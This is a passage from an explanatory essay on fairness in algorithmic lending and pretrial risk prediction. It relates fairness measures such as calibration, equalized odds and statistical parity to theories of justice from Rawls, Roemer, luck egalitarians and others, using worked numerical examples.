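| Record of paying debts | Lender may use it | Relevant qualification | Strong basis for a claim |
| Inherited savings | Lender may use them | Relevant qualification | Applicant did nothing to earn them |
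| Effort that does not improve the odds of repayment | Lender may ignore it | Irrelevant | Counts in the applicant's favour |

Nozick classed reward according to merit as a patterned principle of distribution, a kind he rejected. A defender of merit can reply that the market often rewards luck. Supporters of equal treatment, merit and liberty could all accept a bank that uses a single cut-off based on past repayments, which may be why people so often confuse the three ideas.

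### Why blindness differs from a single cut-off

Formal equality seems to require the bank both to ignore group membership and to hold everyone to the same standard. The bank cannot do both when people with the same record but from different groups are not equally likely to repay.

Suppose a second bank has 200 applicants who have moved house several times in two years, 100 from each group. In group A, moving often is a sign of money trouble, and 40 of the 100 would repay. In group B, most movers are following seasonal work, and 70 would repay. A bad loan costs this bank one and a half times what a good loan earns, so it should lend when the chance of repayment is above 60%. A model that does not use group membership gives all 200 the overall repayment rate of 55%, and the bank refuses them all. If the model used group membership, it would score the applicants in B at 70%, and they would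 get loans.

The blind bank has treated identical records identically, but it has refused people in B with a 70% chance of repaying while lending to other applicants with a 65% chance. Its scores also fail calibration within groups, because they are too high for A and too low for B. More generally, Stanford researcher Sharad Goel writes in the abstract of a talk, *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, that a ban on using protected traits can harm the groups it is meant to protect.

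Hellman (2020) suggests in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that unstable housing may predict reoffending better for white people than for black people. A model that used each person's race could count unstable housing only where it was informative. Many designers think American law prohibits this, but Hellman argues that the law is less of a barrier than they assume.

Removing the protected trait may also achieve little, because other data can stand in for it. A model with no information on race may learn that ZIP codes predict repayment, and in a segregated city ZIP codes also reveal a good deal about race. To prevent this, a regulator would have to decide which traits count as proxies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out four accounts, and they disagree about ZIP codes:

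- If a proxy is any trait that overlaps heavily with race, a ZIP code is a proxy where segregation is severe enough.
- If a proxy is a trait that predicts repayment only because it is correlated with race, a ZIP code probably isn't one, since it also reflects wealth and income.
- If a proxy is a trait that picks out certain people because of past injustice against their race, a ZIP code is one wherever housing discrimination shaped the neighbourhoods.
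- If intention is what matters, a ZIP code is a proxy only when the lender uses it in order to select by race.

The second account fits formal equality well, because it removes predictors that have no independent connection to repayment. The third brings in how people came to live where they do, which formal equality was supposed to leave aside.

Unequal error rates don't prove that a model uses a proxy. In Long's example, the organizers of a caving trip must exclude anyone over six feet tall, but they know only the length of each person's stride. A man and a woman with the same stride are equally likely to be too tall. Even so, of the people who would have fitted, the organizers exclude 40 of the 80 men and 20 of the 100 women. The gap arises because men are taller on average, and the organizers could remove it only by taking sex into account.

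### What each constraint cost in Broward County

The loss from departing from a single cut-off depends on the data. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) gave an early and influential estimate of this loss for pretrial detention, using the Broward County records that ProPublica had collected.

They first showed that a court does the most good by using a single cut-off, much as a bank earns the most money by using one. If detaining someone does as much harm as preventing *c* violent crimes does good, the court should detain everyone whose risk of committing a violent crime is above *c* and nobody whose risk is below it. A court that also wants equal detention rates or equal false positive rates will generally need a different cut-off for each race.

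To measure the difference, they used data on 3,377 black and white defendants and trained their own model to predict an arrest for a violent crime within two years. The model did not use race, and adding race did not make it more accurate. They then compared rules that each detained 30% of defendants, about the share that COMPAS rated medium or high risk. One rule detained the people with the highest risk. The others did the same under one of three constraints: statistical parity, equal false positive rates, or equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of past convictions. They averaged the results over 100 random divisions of the data.

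| Constraint | Detained people who were low risk | Estimated rise in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates given past convictions | 10% | 4% |

"Low risk" defendants here are those whom the single cut-off would have released. Of every 100 people jailed under statistical parity, 17 would therefore have been free under the single cut-off, and 17 higher-risk people were free in their place. The rise in violent crime is measured against the crimes that released defendants would have committed under the single cut-off.

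The single cut-off also had a drawback, since it detained 40% of black defendants but 18% of white defendants. Among those not later arrested for a violent crime, it detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

These estimates cover one county and rest on several assumptions. Corbett-Davies and colleagues treated all violent crimes as equally harmful and detention as equally burdensome for everyone, left out long-term effects, and used arrests as a proxy for crimes. Because they started from ProPublica's data, the error in screening dates that Barenstein later found may also have affected their figures. Still, the table gives a sense of scale and shows that the harm falls on low-risk defendants whom the court would otherwise have released, as well as on the public.

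Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects that most definitions of bias reflect decision-makers' goals, such as profit, and would rather study how automated decisions change people's welfare. The objection applies more clearly to a bank than to the Broward study, because a bank's lost profit matters mainly to its owners, while violent crime harms members of the public, often from the same communities as the defendants.

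### Coins and rooms

The Broward study shows that equalizing error rates can require significant sacrifices, but justice may still demand it. Hedden argues that fairness in prediction does not require equal error rates at all.

Imagine that each person receives a coin at random. The coins are weighted, and a label on each gives its true chance of landing heads. The people then go at random into one of two rooms, and an algorithm has to predict whose coins will land heads. It reads the label, uses that number as the person's score, and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5. With coins that land heads exactly as often as expected, the results might be:

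| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People and their scores | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| People predicted to get heads | 12 | 10 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Heads predictions that are correct | 75% | 60% |
| All predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |

The argument has four steps:

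1. The algorithm is perfectly fair. It ignores the rooms, uses the only relevant information, and predicts as well as anything could.
2. It nevertheless violates statistical parity, equalized odds, predictive parity and every other group measure that Hedden considers, apart from calibration.
3. A perfectly fair algorithm cannot violate a genuine requirement of fairness.
4. So none of the measures it violates is a requirement of fairness.

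The algorithm does worse in room B because the coins there are closer to 50–50 and therefore harder to predict. The conflict that Kleinberg and Chouldechova describe is not the cause, since the two rooms have equal base rates. The example is as much an objection to predictive parity, which Northpointe used to defend COMPAS, as to ProPublica's error rates.

Calibration still holds because a coin labelled 0.6 has a 60% chance of landing heads in either room. That doesn't prove that fairness requires calibration. Hedden's separate reason for thinking it does is that, without calibration, the same score would be evidence of different things depending on a person's group. Long describes the practical effect. If a score of 8 meant an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but only 60% for black defendants, a court that detained everyone who scored 8 or more would be jailing black defendants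 at a lower level of risk, and so applying a double standard, perhaps without knowing it.

Hedden also describes a case with unlabelled coins, in which everyone in one room has a 10% chance of heads and everyone in the other has a 30% chance. The scores can be calibrated only by using which room each person is in. If fairness cannot require both calibration and blindness to group membership, Hedden would rather give up blindness, while a strict defender of formal equality would give up calibration.

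Calibration is not enough for fairness, either. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. In both races, 20% of defendants would reoffend, and the official detains anyone whose risk score is above 30%. He sorts black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but gives every white defendant a score of 20%. The scores are calibrated and the cut-off is the same for everyone, yet he detains only black defendants. Someone who believes in equal treatment must therefore also require the official to use the available information with equal care for both groups.

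### What critics leave of the argument

Hellman, writing shortly before Hedden, questioned whether calibration has much to do with fairness, since a calibrated score bears on what a judge should believe about a defendant, while fairness usually concerns what the judge does. Hellman looks instead at the balance between false positives and false negatives. If it differs between groups, the data may be biased, or the algorithm may be adding to an earlier injustice. The balance differs in the original lending example, and Hellman would treat this as a reason to investigate, not as proof of unfairness. That is compatible with the coin case, since Hedden also allows that unequal errors may be evidence of unfairness.

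Long agrees with Hedden about error rates but pays more attention to decisions. In one example, a teacher's B grades are correct 80% of the time in both sections of a course. In section 1, 20 essays deserve an A and 2 of them wrongly get a B. In section 2, 10 deserve an A and 4 of them wrongly get a B. A student in section 2 complains that 40% of the A essays in his section got the wrong grade, compared with 10% in the other. Long replies that the student can complain about the mistake but not about how the teacher treated his section. The teacher would have read the same essay in the same way in section 1, so the student has no reason to wish he had been there.

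The reply works if the essays are sound evidence. It is less convincing when a group's disadvantages make its members' merits harder to see. The philosopher David Gray Grant, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls this "evidentiary unfairness". For example, poor people who would repay a loan often lack the kind of record that would show it. If the record itself is unfair to a creditworthy low scorer in group B, it doesn't help her to learn that the bank would have refused an applicant from group A with the same record.

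Long's view can lead to different cut-offs for different groups, because a fair rule gives proper weight to the harm of each kind of mistake, and that harm may differ between groups. Suppose jailing a dangerous defendant does as much good as jailing a harmless one does harm. The court should then detain people whose risk is above 50%. If needless detention does twice as much harm in one group, perhaps because families there have fewer savings, the cut-off for that group should rise to two thirds. Long thinks that such differences in the harm of detention might justify different cut-offs for black and white defendants. This justification would hold even if the base rates were equal.

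Hu (2024) makes the most direct attack on calibration in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*. Everybody belongs to many groups, and scores can be calibrated for some of them and not for others. In Hu's example, Emily is a 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8. Among people with that score, the predicted outcome occurs for 80% of white people, 80% of 20-year-olds, 67.5% of women and 70% of young white women. The scores are calibrated by race and by age but not by sex, so it is unclear what Emily's 8 means. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. Only a perfect predictor could be calibrated for every possible group.

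Hu's argument weakens the claim that calibration by race guarantees each person a score with a consistent meaning. Hu thinks the other measures face the same problem whenever people use them to draw conclusions about individuals, but acknowledges that some defences of calibration remain. A court that jails black defendants at a lower level of risk than white defendants is still applying a double standard, whatever Emily's score means. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, reach a more moderate conclusion. They define unfairness as wrongful discrimination and argue that miscalibration is unfair when it leaves a group worse off, which happens only in some settings.

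Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, accept Hedden's verdict on the coins but deny that we can learn much from it about people. Nothing is at stake in the rooms, neither room has a history of mistreatment, and the difference in accuracy is an innocent result of how the coins fell. They think the case begins to look less fair if the game is repeated with real benefits and burdens. Hedden holds instead that payoffs would add luck but no unfairness based on room membership. Even if Hedden is right about that, the example shows only that fairness does not require equal performance in every conceivable situation. Fairness could still require it in a society where some groups have long been worse off.

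Lazar and Stone themselves hold that a model is just only if nobody could improve its performance for disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss of performance for advantaged ones. Suppose that, in the original lending example, records of rent payments would identify many of the 80 creditworthy low scorers in group B without worsening the predictions for group A. If group B is disadvantaged, Lazar and Stone would call it unjust to keep the present model. The bank could use the rent records without lowering its cut-off for anyone, so a defender of equal treatment would have little reason to object.

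## Equality of opportunity and what people answer for

Better records would help people in group B who would repay a loan, but not a woman who could not repay because bad schools had kept her out of well-paid work. Formal equality of opportunity gives her no grounds for complaint, since it leaves aside how applicants acquired their qualifications.

In 1962 the British philosopher Bernard Williams illustrated this limit with an imaginary society that greatly admires its warriors. It used to recruit them only from rich families. Now anyone may compete and the strongest candidates win, but the winners still all come from rich families because everyone else is undernourished. Substantive equality of opportunity would require that poor children get enough food, and perhaps also the training that rich parents buy.

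Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021) point out in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* that a formally fair contest can also widen the gap afterwards. A borrower charged very high interest because of her bad credit is more likely to default, and the default then counts against her next application.

### Fair equality of opportunity

The American philosopher John Rawls set out fair equality of opportunity in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). It requires that positions be open to everyone on merit, and that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into. Arif Khan and colleagues shorten this to "equally talented babies should have equal life prospects". Talented and hard-working people may still do better than others, but a separate rule, the difference principle, limits how much better off they can be.

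According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity*, the main difficulty is that class affects how far people develop their talents and how hard they try. An employer who rewards developed skill therefore partly rewards class. Rewarding native talent instead would lead to strange choices, because a tall, well-coordinated adult who has never practised basketball is not well qualified for a team. Even native talent may depend on class if poor women cannot afford enough food during pregnancy.

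Families cause a similar problem because parents pass on motivation as well as money. Rawls accepted that a society can achieve fair equality of opportunity only imperfectly while families exist. His principle mentions only class, but race and sex also affect people's chances, and some philosophers would extend it to cover both. The principle needs that extension to apply to most disputes about algorithms, which usually concern groups defined by race or sex.

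### Choice and luck

Luck egalitarians think Rawls should have gone further. If it is unfair for a child to do badly because of her parents' class, it also seems unfair for her to do badly because she was born with less talent, since she chose neither. On this view, it is unjust for people to be worse off than others through no choice or fault of their own.

*Luck egalitarianism* (Brouwer and Kloeg, 2025) traces the view to two 1981 articles by the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who later rejected the label. Dworkin distinguished option luck, how deliberate gambles turn out, from brute luck, how other risks turn out. An investor whose shares fall has bad option luck, while someone hit by an unforeseeable meteorite has bad brute luck. Luck egalitarians commonly want governments to make up for brute luck but not for option luck.

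Dworkin imagined an insurance market to decide how much compensation is due. *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2017), a set of Pomona College course notes, gives the example of people born blind. The state asks how much insurance against blindness the average person would have bought if nobody knew whether they were blind. It then collects the premiums from everyone and pays the insured amount to people who are blind.

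The philosophers Richard Arneson and G. A. Cohen developed the view in 1989 but disagreed with Dworkin about what society should equalize. Dworkin wanted equal resources, Arneson wanted equal opportunity for welfare, and Cohen wanted equal access to advantage, which includes both resources and welfare. Cohen used the word "access" because a person may have an opportunity but lack the physical or mental capacity to use it.

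In practice, choice and luck are hard to separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Sydney, whose rich family helps her through university, and Miriam, whose family struggles to pay its bills and who takes a low-paid job. Both made a choice, but Miriam had worse options. If her mother also urgently needed expensive medicine, university might not have been a reasonable option. Effort raises the same problem. The encyclopedia's *Justice and Bad Luck* notes that how hard someone tries may be inseparable from how talented she is.

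### Roemer's rank method

The economist John Roemer tried to turn luck egalitarianism into something a government could calculate. Roemer (2002), in *Equality of opportunity*, objects that Dworkin held people responsible for their preferences but not for their resources, even though growing up with few resources shapes what people come to want. His own method has four steps:

1. Society agrees on a list of circumstances for which it will not hold people responsible.
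2. It sorts people into types, so that everyone in a type has the same circumstances.
3. It ranks the members of each type by effort.
4. It chooses the policy that brings people at the same rank in different types as close as possible to the same result.

Roemer compares people's effort by rank within their type because the spread of effort is a feature of the type, and no single member is responsible for it. Suppose effort is spread evenly between 1 and 2 in an advantaged type, and between 0.25 and 1.25 in a disadvantaged one. A person with an effort of 1.25 would be at the top of the disadvantaged type but only a quarter of the way up the advantaged one. Roemer would say she tried very hard in the first case but not in the second.

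In an earlier essay in Boston Review, Roemer applied the method to smokers with lung cancer. Suppose the median white female college professor of 60 has smoked for 8 years and the median black male steelworker of the same age has smoked for 30. Roemer counts these two as equally responsible, so if the public pays all the professor's medical costs, it should pay all the steelworker's too. A professor who had smoked for 30 years would be much further up her group's distribution and could expect less help.

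A single policy can rarely equalize results at every rank, so Roemer proposes a compromise. Let *v*(*t*, π) be the result for people of type *t* at rank π, where π runs from 0 to 1. The best policy maximizes:

∫ [min over types *t* of *v*(*t*, π)] dπ

At each rank, the formula takes the result of whichever type does worst, and then adds these results up over all the ranks.

The method's results depend heavily on the list of circumstances, because it counts everything else as effort. Roemer admits that this includes luck, and calls the assumption politically conservative. If a bank listed only membership of group A or B, it would hold a poor applicant in B responsible for the whole difference between her score and a rich B applicant's. Adding parental wealth would correct this, but there is no obvious place to stop adding circumstances. If the list were long enough, each type would contain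 one person, and ranking people within their type would be meaningless.

### The price of a bad choice

Even if society could identify people's free choices, it would still have to decide what consequences they should bear for them. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who coined the term "luck egalitarianism" in a critical 1999 article, thought the view made those consequences far too harsh. She imagines a driver who causes a crash by carelessly making an illegal turn. When the emergency crew learn that he was at fault and has no insurance, they leave him to die by the road. According to Anderson, at least one luck egalitarian, Eric Rakowski, would have to call this just.

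Brouwer and Kloeg describe three kinds of reply. A luck egalitarian can accept the conclusion, require everyone to join a public insurance scheme, or add a principle of stakes, which sets the consequences people should bear for their choices. The last reply also helps with the case of Agnes, who is hurt while rescuing a neighbour from a fire. She took the risk deliberately, but under a principle of stakes based on desert, the public would still pay for her treatment.

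A principle of stakes answers Anderson's objection. The driver chose to make the turn, but other people decide whether a careless turn leads to a fine or to his death. If we accept this reply, though, the distinction between choice and luck is no longer enough to determine what anyone is owed. Anderson would abandon that distinction as the basis of justice and ask instead whether people can live together as equals.

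The same question of stakes comes up in lending. Suppose a borrower defaulted at 20 after gambling away her wages. It may be fair to charge her more interest for some years, but it is much less clear that the default should also keep her out of work. New York City bars employers from checking most job applicants' credit histories. Arif Khan and colleagues treat such rules as a way of excluding irrelevant information, but the rules also limit how much one bad financial decision can harm someone.

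A second objection, from Jonathan Wolff, is that people with bad brute luck would have to go through the humiliation of proving that they had failed where others succeeded in order to get help. A lender that wanted to excuse blameless defaults would likewise have to ask borrowers about illnesses, divorces and dismissals.

### Alice, Anna, Bob and Ben

Heidari and colleagues connect these theories to fairness measures using definitions from economics. A person has a circumstance *c* and an effort *e*. Effort covers everything she answers for, including talent if society decides to count it. A policy results in some utility for her, which is how well off she is. F(*u* | *c*, *e*) is the share of people with circumstance *c* and effort *e* whose utility is at most *u*.

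What they call Rawlsian equality of opportunity requires that, for every level of effort and any two circumstances *c* and *c*′:

F(*u* | *c*, *e*) = F(*u* | *c*′, *e*), for every *u*

Their luck egalitarian version replaces effort with Roemer's rank:

F(*u* | *c*, π) = F(*u* | *c*′, π), for every *u*

They illustrate the difference with four job applicants, treating sex as circumstance and years of education as effort.

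| Applicant | Years of education | Rank within own sex | Same prospects under the Rawlsian version | Same prospects under the luck egalitarian version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | First | Bob | Ben |
| Anna | 3 | Second | Nobody | Bob |
| Bob | 5 | Second | Alice | Anna |
| Ben | 7 | First | Nobody | Alice |

Under the luck egalitarian version, an employer might give Alice a better job than Bob, although they have the same education.

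Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the Rawlsian version makes sense only if circumstances do not influence effort. Years of education, as a measure of effort, do not meet that condition if sexism explains why the women average four years and the men six. Rawls himself might also object to this measure, at least once his principle covers sex as well as class, because he compares people by talent and motivation, and Alice may be more talented than Bob and have had to work harder for the same five years.

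In Roemer's model, type, effort and policy together determine a person's result. Heidari and colleagues also allow chance to play a part, so two people with the same circumstances and effort may end up with different results, as long as both groups face the same odds. Many luck egalitarians would not accept this. If a fair lottery made some people rich and others poor, everyone would have had the same chance, but the losers would be worse off through no choice of their own.

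### What each measure assumes

To apply the definitions to predictions, Heidari and colleagues compare what people receive with what they deserve. Let R be the utility a person actually receives, and E the utility she ought to receive given the things for which she answers. Her advantage, U, is the difference:

U = R − E

If a model gave everyone what they deserved, everyone's advantage would be zero. Real models make mistakes, which help some people and hurt others. Equality of opportunity requires that people who deserve the same have the same chances of gaining or losing, whatever their group. Each fairness measure follows from a different choice of E and R. As before, D is the decision (1 for a loan) and Y is the outcome (1 for someone who would repay).

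| Measure | Deserved utility, E | Received utility, R | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | The same for everyone | The decision, D | Rawlsian |
| Equal accuracy | The same for everyone | 1 for a wrong decision, 0 for a right one | Rawlsian |
| Equalized odds | The outcome, Y | The decision, D | Rawlsian |
| Predictive parity | The decision, D | The outcome, Y | Luck egalitarian |

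**Statistical parity** follows if everyone deserves the same and a favourable decision is worth the same to everyone. A lottery for places at a public nursery might meet these conditions if every family has an equal claim. Lending does not fit the second condition well, because a loan that ends in default may leave the borrower worse off.

Heidari and colleagues illustrate statistical parity with an invasive medical examination, but their example fits equal accuracy better. They assume all patients deserve the best result, and the examination is good for people who have the disease and bad for people who do not. A perfect test would then give everyone what they deserve, but it would violate statistical parity if the disease were more common in one group.

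**Equal accuracy** requires the oddest assumption, that every mistake counts as the same amount of utility, whether it helps the person or hurts her. The bank in the lending example satisfies this measure, even though wrongful refusals make up a third of its mistakes in group A and two thirds in group B. Heidari and colleagues consider it a basic ethical problem that the measure doesn't separate helpful errors from harmful ones.

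**Equalized odds** follows if people deserve a loan if and only if they would repay it, and what they receive is the decision itself.

**Predictive parity** reverses the roles of decision and outcome. Under this definition, people deserve what the model predicts for them and receive the actual outcome. Because deserved utility now depends on the model, predictive parity cannot be a case of the Rawlsian version.

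### The proof for equalized odds

In this setting, the Rawlsian version requires that for every level of deserved utility *e* and every level of advantage *u*:

P(U ≤ *u* | G = A, E = *e*) = P(U ≤ *u* | G = B, E = *e*)

If R = D and E = Y, then U = D − Y, and people who deserve the same are people with the same outcome.

1. Among people who would repay, Y is 1. Their advantage is 0 if they get a loan and −1 if they do not. With only two possible values, the distribution of U is the same in both groups exactly when the same share of each group gets a loan: P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B).
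2. Among people who would not repay, Y is 0. Their advantage is 1 if they get a loan and 0 if they do not. The distributions match exactly when P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B).
3. Together, the two equations are equalized odds. Each step also works in reverse, so the Rawlsian version and equalized odds are equivalent.

Subtracting E does not affect this result, because everyone within a comparison has the same E and so the subtraction changes all their utilities by the same amount. Deserved utility matters only because it determines who is compared with whom. The proof would also hold if a loan harmed people who could not repay it, provided the harm was the same in both groups. The moral justification therefore depends entirely on the assumption that people with the same outcome are equally deserving.

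### Does repayment show what someone answers for?

Heidari and colleagues warn that this assumption often fails, because outcomes may reflect past injustice. In the lending example, 360 people in group B would not repay. Suppose 120 of them would have repaid if they had had the schools and jobs available to group A. The base rate in B would then have been 60%, the same as in A. A bank with perfect foresight would satisfy equalized odds exactly and still refuse all 120.

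A luck egalitarian would not say that these 120 people deserve less than borrowers in A. She might also doubt that borrowers who repay only because their parents help them deserve more. Records can also misrepresent outcomes, but this difficulty remains even if the bank's records are perfect.

This doesn't mean the bank should lend to the 120, who would default and might end up worse off. Their complaint is mainly about schools and jobs. Arif Khan and colleagues make this point about Rawls, whose principle concerns people's chances to develop their abilities from childhood onwards. By the time an algorithm makes a decision, it is too late to supply those chances. In their view, computer scientists have reinterpreted Rawls as telling decision-makers to judge talent and motivation while ignoring differences that come from unequal chances. They also object to replacing moral argument with proofs,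 because people choosing a measure may then lose sight of the moral claims they are making.

### Is predictive parity luck egalitarian?

Heidari and colleagues defend the link between predictive parity and luck egalitarianism with two examples, one of which is drunk driving. The law punishes drunk drivers for the risk they take, although only some of them cause an accident. Whether a particular driver hits someone is largely brute luck, so risk seems a better guide to responsibility than outcome. This supports holding people accountable for their predicted risk, at least when the risk comes from something they chose to do.

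The other example is an online course with a difficult oral exam. Students who fail must wait a year to retake it, so the course predicts whether each student will pass, based on how they have studied, to help them decide when to take the exam. Passing benefits students, but the prediction itself neither benefits nor harms them. Students are responsible for how they studied. Predictive parity then means that students predicted to pass are equally likely to do so, whatever their race.

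A loan decision is very different, because an applicant's score may depend on her income, her neighbourhood and other things she never chose. The assumption about what people receive also fits badly. A creditworthy applicant would count as having received a utility of 1, because she would have repaid, even if the bank refused her the loan.

The proof also has a gap, because Roemer's ranks are positions within a group. Heidari and colleagues instead reason that a yes-or-no decision creates only two ranks, so people with the same decision must have the same rank. The bank lends to two thirds of group A and one third of group B, so someone exactly halfway up group A gets a loan and someone exactly halfway up group B does not. Roemer would compare these two people with each other, whereas predictive parity compares each of them with people who received the same decision. The bank satisfies predictive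 parity but gives different results to people at the same rank. Unless prediction is perfect, the two conditions can coincide only if the bank lends to the same share of each group.

Roemer's method leads more naturally to statistical parity. Suppose the outcome that matters is getting a loan, and the bank measures effort by ranking scores within each group. If people at every rank must have the same chance of a loan in A and B, the overall approval rates must also be equal. With 600 loans to make, the bank would lend to the top half of each group. This resembles the way Alice's prospects match Ben's. This approach also assumes that scores within a group reflect effort, which is hardly more plausible than assuming that outcomes do.

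These problems affect how Heidari and colleagues interpret the impossibility theorems. They suggest that equalized odds and predictive parity conflict because they rest on different assumptions about what people deserve. In their view, usually at most one of those assumptions is acceptable, so there is no moral need to satisfy both measures. This interpretation may still be right, since holding people accountable for outcomes differs from holding them accountable for predicted risk, but choosing between the measures is not choosing between Rawls and luck egalitarianism.

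### An experiment with crime predictions

Heidari and colleagues also tried to show what can happen when someone chooses a measure whose assumptions do not hold. They used data on 1,994 American communities, with 101 features such as average family income and police numbers. They trained linear models to predict violent crime per person, reasoning that such predictions could affect policing, house prices and investment. They scaled the crime figures from 0 to 1 and reversed them, so that a higher number meant a safer place. They divided the communities into two groups, those with a white majority and those where most residents were black, Hispanic or Asian.

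They then compared two methods at various permitted levels of error. Their own method maximized the average utility of whichever group was worse off. The other, from earlier work, pushed predictions upwards on average, which tends to close the gaps between groups in over- and under-prediction. It quickly reduced those gaps to zero but left the worse-off group with very low average utility. With their own method, both the gaps and the worse-off group's average utility grew as the permitted error rose.

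The result depends on formulas for utility that Heidari and colleagues say they made up. With *y* for actual safety and *ŷ* for predicted safety, they are:

White-majority communities: *u* = 1 + 0.5*ŷy* − 0.5*ŷ*

Other communities: *u* = 1 + 3*ŷy* + 2*ŷ* − *y*

If actual and predicted safety are both 0.5, the first formula gives 0.875 and the second gives 2.25. With accurate predictions, the first is always at most 1 and the second at least 1. So the "disadvantaged" group in the results is the white-majority one, unless predicted safety for the other communities is far too low. Raising both predictions to 0.7 lowers the white-majority group's utility to 0.825 and raises the other group's to 2.95, which helps explain why a method that pushes predictions upwards did so badly. The experiment shows that equal errors need not make the worse-off group better off, but it gives little evidence about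 which real neighbourhoods would suffer, or how much.

Their method also leaves out responsibility. It compares the average utility of whole groups, whereas Roemer's main formula compares people at the same rank. Suppose that in one group the half who try less get 1 and the half who try more get 9, while everyone in the other group gets 5. Comparing the equal averages shows no problem, but people who try hard get 9 in one group and only 5 in the other. Roemer did accept comparing averages as an alternative, and it is easier to calculate.

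### A weak link between measures and theories

Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021), in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, compared common fairness measures with the main theories of distributive justice and concluded that the link was weak. The only two connections they found were that measures such as equalized odds and predictive parity apply equality of opportunity to the distribution of errors, and that statistical parity reflects luck egalitarianism. They say they agree with Heidari and colleagues about statistical parity, but Heidari and colleagues list it as Rawlsian. Others have classed it as simple egalitarianism. Since statistical parity has been connected with three different theories, we cannot tell which theory someone holds from their use of the measure by itself.

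Kuppler and colleagues think the first connection is a mistake. People may deserve or need different amounts of money or help, but nobody deserves a higher risk of error. Equalized odds allows a system to make more mistakes about people who would repay than about people who would not, as long as each error rate is the same in both groups. Kuppler and colleagues would rather give everyone the same chance of a correct prediction. However, there can be good reasons to accept more errors of one kind. A court may accept wrongly releasing more people in order to wrongly jail fewer.

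A later article, *From fair predictions to just decisions* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2022), proposes making predictions as accurate as possible for everybody and using a separate rule, based on a theory of justice, to determine who gets what. A bank might have a just rule of lending to the people most likely to repay, but still treat women unfairly because its model underestimates their chances of doing so. Separating predictions from the rule would make the moral choice easier to see but would not remove it, because someone still has to decide what the model should predict and which errors matter most.

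If the link between theories of justice and fairness measures is weak, a bank cannot defend a measure just by citing a philosopher, and showing that the bank fails a measure is not enough to prove an injustice. Both the bank and its critics must also explain what the good being distributed is for and why people have a claim to it. Kuppler and colleagues describe an employment agency that offers training to people who are likely to stay unemployed. If discrimination makes it harder for women to find work, offering training to men and women at equal rates, as statistical parity requires, would ignore women's greater need. They take this to show the limits of luck egalitarianism, but a luck egalitarian could also object to statistical parity here, since being a victim of discrimination is bad brute luck.

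Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women are registered with the agency, and 200 of the men and 400 of the women would still be out of work after six months. The agency can identify these 600 people without error but has only 300 training places. Under statistical parity, it would train 150 men and 150 women, which is 75% of the men who need training but only 37.5% of the women. Under equal true positive rates, it would train 100 men and 200 women, which is half of those in need in each group. A luck egalitarian has some reason to favour statistical parity when loans reward qualifications that people had unequal chances to acquire, but the same theory supports equal true positive rates when training makes up for bad luck.

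## Equal shares, need and priority to the worst off

A luck egalitarian would want to know why someone was out of work before offering her training. In other theories of distributive justice, only how people end up matters. For example, Kuppler and colleagues describe claims of need as stronger the further a person is from a goal such as survival or a decent life, even if she is partly to blame for her situation. These theories differ on which results are best.

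### Five ways to rank the same results

Suppose a government can choose among five policies, and a number *u* measures how well off each of three people would be. Each theory then has a simple goal:

- **Equality of outcome:** minimize max *u* − min *u*, the gap between the best and worst off.
- **Sufficiency:** maximize the number of people with *u* ≥ *t*, where *t* is enough for a decent life (here, 10).
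- **Priority to the worse off:** maximize Σ √*u*.
- **Maximin:** maximize min *u*, the welfare of the worst-off person.
- **Utilitarianism:** maximize Σ *u*, the total.

The square root gives more weight to gains at the bottom, so raising someone from 1 to 4 adds as much to the sum as raising someone from 16 to 25. Other formulas with this property would also express priority to the worst off. Maximin is the usual mathematical version of Rawls's difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they are to the greatest benefit of the worst off.

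| Policy | Welfare of the three people | Gap | Number with enough | Sum of square roots | Lowest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 4, 4 | **0** | 0 | 6.0 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 9 | 4 | 0 | 7.7 | **5** | 20 |
| 3 | 4, 9, 16 | 12 | 1 | **9.0** | 4 | 29 |
| 4 | 2, 10, 10 | 8 | **2** | 7.7 | 2 | 22 |
| 5 | 1, 4, 30 | 29 | 1 | 8.5 | 1 | **35** |

Each theory supports a different policy. Utilitarians choose policy 5, although it leaves one person with almost nothing. They often favour sharing money more equally because an extra pound does more for a poor person than for a rich one. That argument doesn't apply here because the numbers already measure welfare.

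The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defended sufficiency with an example retold in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024). Ten people each need five units of a medicine to survive, but there are only 40 units. If everyone gets four units, all ten die, whereas giving five units each to eight people saves those eight. Sufficiency looks less attractive in policy 4, which puts two people above the threshold but leaves the third at 2, when policy 2 would have given her 5.

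### The levelling-down objection

All three people are better off under policy 2 than under policy 1, yet equality of outcome favours policy 1. The British philosopher Derek Parfit made this problem famous in the 1990s as the levelling-down objection. If inequality is bad in itself, then sighted people losing their sight would be in one way an improvement, even though it would not help blind people. Parfit found this hard to believe. Someone who gives priority to the worse off avoids the problem because she cares about how badly off people are, not how they compare with others.

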